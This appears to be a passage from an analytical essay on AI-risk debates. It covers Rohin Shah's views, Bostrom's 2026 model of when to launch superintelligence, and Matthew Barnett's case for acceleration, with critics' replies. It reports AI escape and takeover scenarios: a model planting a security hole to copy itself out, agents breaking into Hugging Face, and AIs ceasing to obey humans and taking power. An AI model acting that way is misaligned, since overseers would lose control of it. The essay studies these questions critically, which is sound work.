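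Another commenter in the LessWrong thread took this to mean that Shah is ready to support a pause if danger is imminent. That goes a little further than his phrase, "possibly slowing down, or pausing development." His team only advises, and Google's chief executive can overrule it. Shah didn't expect companies to keep public commitments they had come to regret, and preferred outside auditors with real access. A reader who trusts companies less than he does could share his risk estimate and still want a law.

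He didn't mention the deaths that delay would cause, or any other benefit of speed. Someone who accepts his 2019 figure and wants faster AI would need such a benefit, because even if only present lives count, a year's delay would on average save as many lives as it lost if it cut a 10 percent risk to about 9.2 percent.

Shah's reasons for optimism are also reasons not to rush. He expects people to fix problems as they appear, which takes time. By "gradual" he means that AI improves in step with the computing power and labor that go into it, and he accepts that this could happen very fast once AI does the research. He thinks AI would then speed up alignment research as well, because it is so similar to AI research. He was much less sure that governments would keep up. He proposed finding ways to make governance faster, though the same concern could be used to argue for slowing AI down.

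He still firmly supported safety research. He thought the arguments for misalignment were strong enough to justify significant effort, and he called company safety teams probably the biggest force for making AI systems safe on a technical level. Part of their work is to treat an AI inside the company as an employee who might be hostile, giving it few permissions and monitoring it constantly. He said he would change his mind a great deal if an audit caught a model planting a security hole so that it could copy itself out of the company. He recorded the interview seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it doesn't include his view of that incident.

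## Nick Bostrom: the deaths that delay would cost

In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling space. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, people who face a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone should, in the basic model, wait less than three years before launching it. In some cases they shouldn't wait at all. The results differ because Bostrom counts different people in the two papers, not because he decided that AI is safer than he had thought.

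### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* begins as an argument for speed. Bostrom estimated that the stars in our local supercluster could support so many people that every second of delay in settling them means losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, seems obliged to hurry.

He then pointed out that a delay loses only a small fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use one billion of those years, a 1 percent chance of losing everything would be as bad as losing 10 million years for certain. A utilitarian should therefore put safety far ahead of speed.

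But Bostrom made an exception for the person-affecting view, which holds that only existing people matter. On this view, humanity has to survive, and the people alive now also have to live long enough to enjoy what comes. Someone who holds it has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe. Bostrom described this tradeoff in a few paragraphs in 2003 and quantified it in 2026.

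Bostrom had shown signs of shifting his emphasis. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points to an interview Bostrom gave in October 2025 and, in retrospect, to his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, which argues that human life could stay meaningful after superintelligence had ended scarcity and work. The new paper still came as a bit of a shock to Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his biggest influences on AI. Häggström does not think Bostrom has backed away from his earlier view of the danger.

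### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, which he prefers to some other writers' comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill them if they refuse the operation. He thinks everyone alive is in a similar position, since without some radical advance in medicine they will die within several decades.

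In his first model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

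Suppose that launching kills everyone at once with probability x and otherwise gives them the 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy when

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent**

The general formula also allows life to get better as well as longer. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it, launching beats never launching when

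**x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)**

If life becomes twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 percent, and if it becomes ten times as good, to 99.7 percent.

The limit is this high mostly because of the assumed 1,400 years of life. Bostrom also considers a case where AI leaves aging alone and adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 more years instead of 40. The limit is then 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If expected years of life are all that matters, even this fairly modest benefit can offset a one in three chance of killing everyone. The limit rises to 67 percent if all 60 years are twice as good as life is now, and to 93 percent if they are ten times as good.

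Bostrom uses the formula to calculate how much risk would be worth taking, which doesn't require a low estimate of the actual risk. His tables cover risks from 1 percent to 99 percent.

### Choosing a date

In practice people can also launch AI later. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. At 10 percent a year, a risk of 20 percent falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two.

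If p₀ is the risk today, and r is the yearly rate of safety progress in continuous form (r = −ln(1 − g), where g is the percentage removed per year), the average person's expected remaining years with a launch at time t are

**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁**

The first part is the life that people get while they wait. The second multiplies the share of people still alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years they would then gain. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best date, and the result is easiest to understand as a level of risk. People should wait until the remaining risk has fallen to

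**(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

and then launch. If the risk is already below that level, they should launch immediately. The waiting times in this table are Bostrom's, and the second column follows from his formula.

| Risk removed per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
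| 0% | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

The top row repeats the simple model. If waiting achieves nothing, the only choice is whether to launch at all, and the limit is 97 percent.

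The table shows why both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. When progress is slow, another year of waiting removes so little risk that it isn't worth the deaths. When progress is fast, people should hold out for a much safer system, but they don't have to wait long to get it. The longest waits come in between, where each year still helps but the work takes a long time. (Bostrom's own table also lists 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent and 1 percent progress. That looks like a copying error, since his formula gives about 31 years.)

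According to this model, someone who believed that AI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that safety work removed only 1 percent of that risk each year, should launch today. This is a clear example of accepted risk, because they should still launch if a critic convinced them that the danger was 60 percent.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

These results count a year of life in the distant future the same as a year now. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom models this with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 expected years count for about 33, while the 40 years without AI count for about 18. This lowers the highest risk worth taking, in a choice between now and never, from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

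For someone who puts the initial risk at 50 percent and expects safety work to progress 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best plan from launching now to waiting 29 years. With 10 percent progress, it lengthens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 11.3. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. That is true of most of his table, but not where the risk is high and safety work is slow.

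Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, among the most pessimistic people in the debate, think superintelligence would almost certainly doom humanity and want a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom says that a reasonably early launch raises life expectancy even on highly pessimistic assumptions. Yet with a 95 percent risk, 1 percent yearly safety progress and a 3 percent discount rate, the best launch date in his table is 93 years away. If life after the launch is twice as good, the wait is still 44 years. So someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the risk can reject their moral concern for future people and still support a delay that most people now alive would not outlive.

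The more life would improve after launch, the stronger the case generally is for launching early, but only up to a point. With 10 percent safety progress and the same discount rate, no improvement is large enough to justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34 percent, because people can wait a little and get the same improvement with better odds. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also starts to favor an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

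Bostrom's last adjustment is for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, so he uses estimates from health economics to make each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before. With his middle estimate, a life twice as long is about 1.67 times as good, which makes the coin flip a bad bet. This adjustment lengthens waits moderately. For example, with a 50 percent starting risk, 10 percent safety progress, a 3 percent discount rate and a life that becomes twice as good, the wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4.

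Even in the cautious version, the recommended launch carries a risk that would alarm most safety researchers. In that example, the risk at launch is still 20.6 percent. With 1 percent progress, the recommended wait is 4.4 years and the risk at launch is 47.9 percent.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far, Bostrom has assumed that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety improves at a constant rate. He then divides the wait into two phases. In the first, AGI doesn't exist yet, so researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developers delay deploying it widely. He expects safety work to speed up when the second phase begins, because researchers can test the real system and get it to help them, and then to slow down as the easier problems run out.

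He assumes, for illustration, that risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the second phase, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The first 1.3 years remove nearly half the risk, and the next five remove less than a quarter of what remains. The best pause in many of his scenarios therefore lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. If AGI were available today, that would be the best pause for a person who put the risk at 20 or 50 percent. The best pause would last 3.6 months for someone who put it at 5 percent, and 6.3 years for someone who put it at 80 percent.

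He then considers shortening the first phase too. If AGI would normally arrive in five years, with safety improving by 5 percent a year until then, someone who puts the initial risk of catastrophe at 20 or 50 percent should, if possible, get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch. The launch would come 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly toward AGI and be ready to slow down before full deployment. The first half is a case for speeding up AGI development, which goes well beyond opposing a pause. But he says that the date of AGI may be hard to change much, and that a small change in the length of the later pause probably matters more.

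The second half requires someone to slow down. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer spending part of its lead on precautions, because this requires no new regulator and ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he says any lead today is only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore probably require government action or a deal between rivals. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

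Bostrom considers government pauses more dangerous in several ways than a company giving up its lead. A pause might come too early and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Badly designed rules might slow useful applications without reducing the real danger. If people call for a pause and don't get one, and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to them. These concerns are reasonable, but they also apply to the part of his advice that calls for slowing down. Hurrying toward AGI could also use up some of the trust and spare time that a later pause would require.

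Bostrom adds safety tests to another version of the model. The developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and a system with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe fails a test only one time in five. The best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, they shorten the pause by about two years and raise the risk slightly. Bostrom says the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

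### How quickly people die while they wait

One of Bostrom's assumptions makes short delays look much deadlier than they are. In his model, everyone has the same chance of dying each year until superintelligence arrives, whatever their age. An average of 40 remaining years requires that chance to be 2.5 percent. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting, instead of the actual 62 million.

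The model's average lifetime is correct, but its timing of deaths is wrong. Most people alive today are young enough to have a good chance of surviving the next decade. The model spreads their deaths from old age evenly over time, which places many of those deaths in the years when people would be waiting for safer AI.

Bostrom's formula uses a death rate more than three times too high, and correcting it changes the results considerably. With 10 percent yearly safety progress, the risk at which people should launch drops from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Someone who starts at 20 percent risk should then wait around ten years, rather than the 8.1 months in Bostrom's table. The exact number depends on how fast the death rate rises as today's population ages, but a recommendation to launch within months depends heavily on the overestimate. The 97 percent limit stays the same because it depends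 only on average lifetimes, and intermediate rates of safety progress still produce the longest waits.

This also weakens the case for acceleration. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent, skipping those five years means launching at a risk of about 26 percent instead of 20. The six extra points of extinction risk amount to nearly 500 million expected deaths, while getting the medicine five years earlier would prevent about 310 million, and only if the launch went well. Acceleration therefore causes more expected deaths than it prevents in this example. Someone who still favors it has to rely on the other benefit in Bostrom's model, that people who would have lived anyway start their better lives five years sooner.

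The formula's results also vary widely from person to person. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would lower death rates to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Someone who already has that death rate loses almost no expected lifespan by waiting another year, so nearly any reduction in risk makes the wait worthwhile. But someone with a one in ten chance of dying this year should want to launch as soon as the risk is below about 48 percent, if safety improves by 10 percent a year.

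Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favors speed. If years beyond about 70 added little to a life, the best launch date would be significantly later, but he rejects that view, partly because old people themselves don't seem to hold it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

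He also says that the best date to launch AGI would change if anti-aging treatments arrived without superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to survive that long. Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough, which is a gap in an argument that depends on how many people would die without AI. The gap matters more for longer delays, which would give such treatments more time to arrive.

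### When future people count

The argument for launching at a high risk depends on counting only people alive today. *Astronomical Waste*, which also counts future people, implies that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. If only present lives count, the delay must lower the risk by 0.76 percentage points, more than 7 million times as much.

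An impersonal view still doesn't imply waiting forever, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed that background danger against the one-time danger of launching superintelligence. According to Bostrom, the best moment in Binder's model comes when safety is improving at the same proportional rate as the background danger is adding up. If h is the yearly risk of some other extinction, this means launching when the risk from AI has fallen to

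**h / (h + r)**

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, with human extinction in place of individual deaths. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of wiping out humanity each year (a figure invented for this example). If safety progress cuts the AI risk by 10 percent a year, people should launch when the risk is down to about 0.9 percent, which takes about 29 years from a starting risk of 20 percent. If progress cuts the risk by only 2 percent a year, they should launch at nearly 5 percent.

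Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger gambles, and Bostrom's tables show how large those could get. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk, because these actors might launch a safer system earlier.

Even without a fully impersonal view, people who give some weight to future generations could accept a longer delay. One reader of Bostrom's paper on LessWrong supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the basic timing model, with a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6. They could wait this much longer because life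 expectancy falls only slowly at first when launch is delayed past the best date.

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. At 1 percent a year, the total risk would pass 10 percent in the eleventh year. Jones found that the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If people are already rich and gain little from more money, faster growth doesn't justify a small risk of extinction. But the planner should tolerate far more total risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

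In Jones's model, AI keeps adding risk for as long as it runs, so the planner has to decide when to stop it. Bostrom's model puts all the danger at the launch, and the planner has to decide when that should happen. In both models, though, the prospect of longer lives makes a large gamble look reasonable.

Bostrom presented his results as partial. In a note on the LessWrong version, he said that he had planned to analyze the impersonal view too, but had left that for future work that might never get done. He also left out questions he considers important but harder to handle, such as whether digital minds have moral status. He wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When a reader criticized the person-affecting view, he replied that he would not argue that it was correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be part of a more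 plausible view and was worth studying separately.

Bostrom has accepted the risk only conditionally. He shows that people who care only about those now alive could rationally take a large risk of extinction. He doesn't say how much weight the interests of people now alive should have against those of future people, so his own preferred date remains unknown.

### Consent and what people want

Häggström thinks these qualifications let Bostrom deny responsibility for reckless advice by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. He thinks Bostrom should answer for choosing to publish this analysis now and put off the impersonal one, perhaps until it is too late to matter.

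Philosophers often work out the consequences of a view they don't fully hold, and there is nothing wrong with Bostrom doing so. *Astronomical Waste* had already covered much of the impersonal side years earlier. But people can easily repeat "swift to harbor, slow to berth" without the condition that only existing people count. A policymaker who remembered just the slogan would think Bostrom had recommended racing to AGI.

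Häggström also objects that the calculation ignores what existing people want. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He cites no survey, but Bostrom's adjustment for caution doesn't settle the matter either. It accounts only for how much people value additional years, and leaves out whether they want to live in a world transformed by superintelligence or want humanity to continue after them.

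Bostrom considers that people care about others. An old person might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild might want an earlier one for the grandparent's. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out, which seems fair for people who are already alive. But Häggström also cares about generations who don't exist yet, and they have no elderly relatives whose needs would balance theirs. Because Häggström himself exists, Bostrom's decision to count only existing people isn't a reason to leave out this preference.

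Someone could reply that people are confused and would want the longer life if they thought about it properly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he won't support a kind that pursues radically longer lives for people at a 95 percent risk of killing everybody.

He proposes that no one build superintelligence without informed consent. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

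Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong. He said that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but someone may still want to analyze the options to inform that choice. This is a good defense of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery is still flawed because one patient's operation doesn't require anyone else to have it. With AI, the healthy 20-year-old and the dying patient must have the same operation on the same day, although very different dates would be best for them.

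A majority vote would not fully solve that problem. A vote to launch would impose the risk on everyone who had refused it, and a vote to wait would deny people who were about to die their only chance of a cure. Häggström's rule makes waiting the default and requires consent only for launching. Someone who accepts the surgery comparison would dispute that. The case for his default is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a society that delays can still change its mind.

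### Killing 97 percent to help the rest

The LessWrong reader who had considered giving up a tenth of life expectancy for future generations also used a footnote in Bostrom's paper to argue that the simple model has a horrible consequence. According to the footnote, the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97 percent of people die. In the second case, the surviving 3 percent would live for 1,400 years. That averages 42 years per person across humanity, slightly more than the 40 expected without AI, so the model counts the trade as an improvement.

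The reader added that the trade is better than Bostrom's gamble for anyone who cares even slightly about future people, because a surviving 3 percent could have children and rebuild, while a failed gamble would leave nobody to do so. A person who finds the trade monstrous should therefore find the gamble at least as bad.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97 percent, and was never meant to show that a risk that high is acceptable. The model leaves out factors such as fairness and the declining value of extra years, some of which his later models include. He also said that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results were the same. A lottery that gives everyone equal chances still leaves some people dead and others living for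 centuries, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes.

Bostrom is right about the 97 percent figure, and critics who quote it as his recommendation misrepresent him. But as the reader told him, the reader's point still applies to the later models. Launching at a risk of 20.6 percent, as recommended in the cautious version, gives each person the same prospects as a plan that is certain to kill one in five people, or about 1.7 billion.

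The difference between killing and allowing doesn't clearly help Bostrom either. Launching a superintelligence could kill people, while holding back would only allow deaths from aging, so someone who thinks it is worse to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them should be more reluctant to launch than his calculation implies. The concern about unequal outcomes gives him a better answer, since a failed launch would at least treat everyone alike. But that answer requires seeing some advantage in a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, and anyone who wants humanity to continue will think the lack of survivors makes it worse.

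## Matthew Barnett: low extinction risk and the value of AI successors

Bostrom calculated what follows if only people now alive count, but didn't say how much they should count. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who has since co-founded an AI startup, gives their interests substantial weight and wants advanced AI sooner. He puts the chance that AI will directly cause human extinction at a few percent, which suggests that he favors speed because he lowered his risk estimate. But he also thinks AI systems could come to run the world without anything terrible having happened, and in 2023 he had described a very similar future as very bad.

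| Date | Outcome | How likely he thought it was | How good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People gradually lose power to AI, or die out | "Somewhat likely", but not above 50 percent | Very bad |
| April 2024 | AIs with goals of their own join society and seek legal rights | More likely than a surprise takeover | Perhaps a net benefit to people |
| 2025 | AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years | About 4 percent | Not stated with the figure |
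| 2025 | AIs take power by force | Unlikely | Bad |
| 2025 | People hand power to AIs by legal means | No figure | Good, or at least neutral |
| January 2026 | AI directly causes human extinction | "Very low" | A disaster for everyone alive, but not for the distant future |

### The 2023 scenario

In 2023 Barnett described what he considered the most likely way for AI to go badly. AI systems gradually get better at almost everything, and people use them to automate work. Within one to ten years, AI and robots go from producing 10 percent of economic output to producing nearly all of it. Human labor is no longer worth much, so people retire and hand power to AI systems, keeping only their titles. At first almost all the AIs are fine with working for people, though their values differ slightly from what people want. Then those values drift, and at some point the AIs decide to stop listening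 to humans. People end up disempowered or extinct, perhaps within years of the first AGI.

Barnett said he wasn't sure what to do about this scenario because it involves no serious alignment failure and doesn't require any AI to deceive people. He put its probability below 50 percent, mainly because people could ask AI systems to predict the outcome and suggest ways to avoid it.

In 2025 a critic quoted the scenario as evidence that Barnett had changed his mind. Barnett replied that his views on factual and moral questions had changed, but less than the critic thought, and that the scenario was still his best guess at how things could go wrong. He said he had mistakenly used "disempowerment" for two different things. He thought it would be bad for AIs to take power by force, but probably good, or at least neutral, for people to hand it over willingly through law and trade. He said that in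 2023, too, he had objected mainly to the violent kind.

The scenario only partly supports this reading. Most of it describes a peaceful transfer, in which people give up power because AIs do the work better. In the last step, the AIs stop obeying, though they are still nominally required to. If "very bad" referred only to that step and what followed, Barnett's values may have changed little. But in 2023 he stressed that the outcome could come about without deception and despite near-perfect alignment, which would be odd if he was mainly worried about force. So he probably did come to think better of a peaceful transfer.

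It is harder to tell how far his estimate fell, because "somewhat likely" covered both disempowerment and extinction, with no deadline, while the 4 percent covers only extinction that AI directly causes within 30 years. In a hypothetical case, someone expects a 30 percent chance of a peaceful transfer of power, a 6 percent chance of a violent takeover with survivors and a 4 percent chance of extinction. Their p(doom) is 40 percent if all three outcomes count as doom, 10 percent if only the violent ones do, and 4 percent if only extinction does, even though their expectations are the same in each case.

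### Reasons for a low estimate

Barnett listed his reasons for thinking catastrophe unlikely in April 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a forum thread he had started in 2020. He doubted that any single AI would become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expected AIs with their own goals to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade with people, because trade would usually serve them better than war. He argued that genetically engineered people might also become smarter than everyone else, and nobody would infer from this that they would overthrow the government.

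Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Barnett that a worldwide surprise takeover was not so likely, but was possible enough to need serious safeguards. The comparison with engineered people is also largely circular, since such people would inherit human instincts along with their intelligence. And several cooperating AIs might manage a takeover that none could manage alone.

Barnett's second reason was that alignment would probably be somewhat easy. He had spent dozens of hours testing GPT-4 and found it more ethical and law-abiding than a large fraction of humans, even in strange thought experiments that its training data almost certainly didn't contain. He also thought that judging an action is usually easier than coming up with it, so, like Belrose and Pope, he expected each generation of AIs to help people oversee the next.

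Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that if this worked, GPT-2 should be able to oversee GPT-4 through a chain of models of intermediate size. He said researchers who had tried such chains found that they helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers. Greenblatt thought a chain might work if every model in it reasoned carefully about what better-informed humans would want, but he didn't think GPT-4 was aligned or capable enough to do that.

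By January 2026 Barnett was putting more weight on experience with deployed AI. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he wrote that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thought the same was happening with AI, since newer models were better at doing what users want and following their safety guidelines. He therefore still expected little benefit from a delay.

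The comparison works best for failures that people survive. Engineers can study a crashed plane and change the next one, but nobody could study a successful AI takeover to prevent a second one. Barnett's argument depends on smaller failures revealing the cause of a large one in time to avert it, as Shah's did.

Barnett went too far when he wrote that almost the only support for hidden deception in current models was that it was logically possible. Shah had already examined real examples from tests, though he found most of them unlike the real danger. Six months after Barnett's essay came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which counts against the claim that models were getting better at staying within their limits.

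### Nearly the same estimate, the opposite advice

Greenblatt favored a well-timed pause, although his estimate of extinction risk was close to Barnett's. In their 2025 discussion, he gave an 85 percent chance that AI powerful enough to transform the world would arrive within 30 years. If it arrived, he put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 30 percent, and if a takeover happened, the chance that everyone would die at 25 percent. Multiplying these gives about a 6 percent chance of extinction, compared with Barnett's 4 percent.

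They disagreed more about takeovers that would leave survivors. Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill half of humanity on average and that AIs might mistreat some of the survivors. He considered a takeover roughly as bad for people now alive as the death of three-fifths of them. He estimated that a year of delay would be worthwhile if it removed about a fortieth of the takeover risk, even for someone who cared only about people now alive.

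They also disagreed about what a pause would achieve, which matters at least as much. Greenblatt thought a two-year pause could cut the takeover risk by a third to a half. If it cut Barnett's 4 percent by the same proportion, it would save about 109 million to 164 million expected lives, compared with 124 million deaths in two years of waiting. Someone who accepts Barnett's estimate and counts only present lives could therefore favor or oppose the pause, depending on which end of Greenblatt's range they believe.

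Barnett also opposed a pause because he expected AI to make life much richer as well as longer, and because he feared that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would leave the world less free. Greenblatt thought a slowdown would probably spread power more widely, because otherwise AI might advance too quickly for anyone outside a few companies to respond.

### An asteroid and an AI

Barnett differs from most people with a low estimate in his argument about what would be lost if he were wrong. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed because humanity would lose its whole future if it went extinct. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid, since a big enough impact would kill everyone and might also prevent complex life from evolving again and spreading into space.

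But AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, and they could build their own civilization and settle the stars that humans would have settled. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive at the time, but it would not end intelligent life. The future Bostrom wanted to protect, with room for far more than 10²³ lives, could still happen with different inhabitants.

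If this is right, the deaths that delay would cause matter even on the impersonal view. Barnett adds that in almost every story of AI killing everyone, the AI is extraordinarily capable, and that such an AI could just as easily cure aging.

A commenter called Aaron disputed the phrase "just as easily". He wrote that curing aging is one narrow goal, while the destruction of humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale. Great capability makes both outcomes possible, but how likely each one is depends on alignment, so this part of the argument still relies on Barnett's low risk estimate.

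Barnett had been developing the idea since at least February 2024, when he asked why effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, had done so little work on the case for speeding up AI. Many of them sympathize with total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by their total well-being. The theory gives humans no priority over other conscious beings and generally favors large populations. Since AI populations could grow far larger than human ones, Barnett suggested treating faster AI as a kind of "population accelerationism".

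The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about AI successors before Barnett did, in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. Will Aldred, replying to Barnett, described the essay's proposal as a plan B: if alignment fails, make sure the misaligned AI is at least a "good successor". Under that plan, people have to work to get a good successor. Barnett expects AI successors to have moral value comparable to humans' by default, so that work would have much less to add.

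The population argument gives only weak support for hurrying. Another commenter calculated that getting AI a year earlier would increase the cosmic resources available to civilization by about one part in 10 billion. Barnett asked what this gain was being compared with to make it seem tiny, since he doubted that safety work would have lasting effects either. In a later discussion he was more guarded and said he withheld strong judgment on whether acceleration was harmful from a utilitarian point of view. He thought the case for acceleration was much clearer when based on the interests of people alive now.

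### Extinction without successors

The replacement argument also depends on the AIs being able to survive without people. Toby Tremlett objected that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could maintain themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power plants would fail and the AIs would stop too. This would be the same kind of loss as the asteroid. Tremlett considered this unlikely but thought it called for a lot of caution.

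Barnett has estimated a chance of around 1 percent that all intelligent life from Earth, including AIs, will die out this century. He argued that no mass extinction since vertebrates first colonized land has wiped out every species capable of complex thought, that humans can live in almost any climate, and that people who commit genocide want to destroy their rivals, not themselves. He also expected artificial life to become very hard to kill, because engineers could design it to carry compact instructions for copying itself, as a seed does, and to run on many sources of energy.

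Barnett accepted that some people might not call 1 percent very low. He also acknowledged that someone who counts future lives as Bostrom did would take even a hundredth of a percentage point seriously. He preferred to work on making the transition to artificial life go well. That may be the better use of effort, but it doesn't justify ignoring the remaining risk when someone proposes to go faster.

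His two estimates imply that if AI wiped out humanity, AIs would carry on in at least three out of four cases. He puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 4 percent, and the chance of all intelligent life dying out this century at only 1 percent. He gave the figures in separate discussions, so this is only a rough check, but it fits his argument.

### Whether the successors would be conscious

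Barnett thinks it is deeply confused to object that a civilization of AIs might feel nothing and so might have no moral value. He quotes Bostrom's phrase for such a world, "a Disneyland without children". In his view, the objection assumes that biological material has some special quality that computers can't reproduce. In 2024 he had given two more reasons for valuing AIs. Physicalist theories, which explain consciousness as a physical process, suggest that sophisticated AIs would be conscious, and AIs trained on human data would probably share many human social and moral concepts.

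But a conscious AI might not have a life worth living. Dylan Richardson thought Barnett was far too confident that AI minds would resemble ours. As a random guess, he gave a 50 percent chance that AIs would have only brief mental states that begin and end with each task. He thought they might also suffer until people gave them positive feedback, or form one enormous mind instead of a society. Richardson doubted that such beings would build a civilization, let alone settle the cosmos.

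Richardson's percentage means little, but his objection is good. Training on human data teaches a model to produce the kinds of things people say. That is some reason to expect it to handle human concepts well, but much weaker evidence about what it feels, if anything. Barnett is right that running on a computer doesn't rule out consciousness, but his argument depends on AIs having experiences comparable in worth to those of humans, which nobody has established.

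Barnett has two answers to the problem. First, he wrote in 2024 that preference utilitarianism values beings getting what they want, possibly even if they aren't conscious. Second, he argues that even if AIs had no moral value, supporters of a delay would have to show that it permanently improves the distant future, and if AIs will inherit the world anyway, a delay only postpones when they do.

### Whether their values would be good

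In 2024, Barnett responded to the concern that even conscious AIs might run the world badly by arguing that humans are a low standard for comparison. People run factory farms, and he saw little reason to trust their inherent kindness over that of an unaligned AI. He admitted that AIs could be even more callous than humans. He also doubted that moral values would determine what happens to the universe's resources, because he thought the forces that shape economic consumption would matter more.

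Barnett said that, from an impartial moral standpoint, giving human values priority over AI values is largely arbitrary. He respects the rights of people whose values he vehemently rejects, and he would treat AIs the same way. He was happy to give AIs some control of the future, just as he would give some to human children who didn't share all his values.

That is a good argument for not mistreating AIs, but a less convincing reason to be relaxed about who ends up in control. Respecting a person's rights doesn't require putting that person in charge, and people limit each other's power because they don't trust everyone's values. The comparison with children also depends on the new generation caring about its parents, which most children do for reasons that may not apply to AIs.

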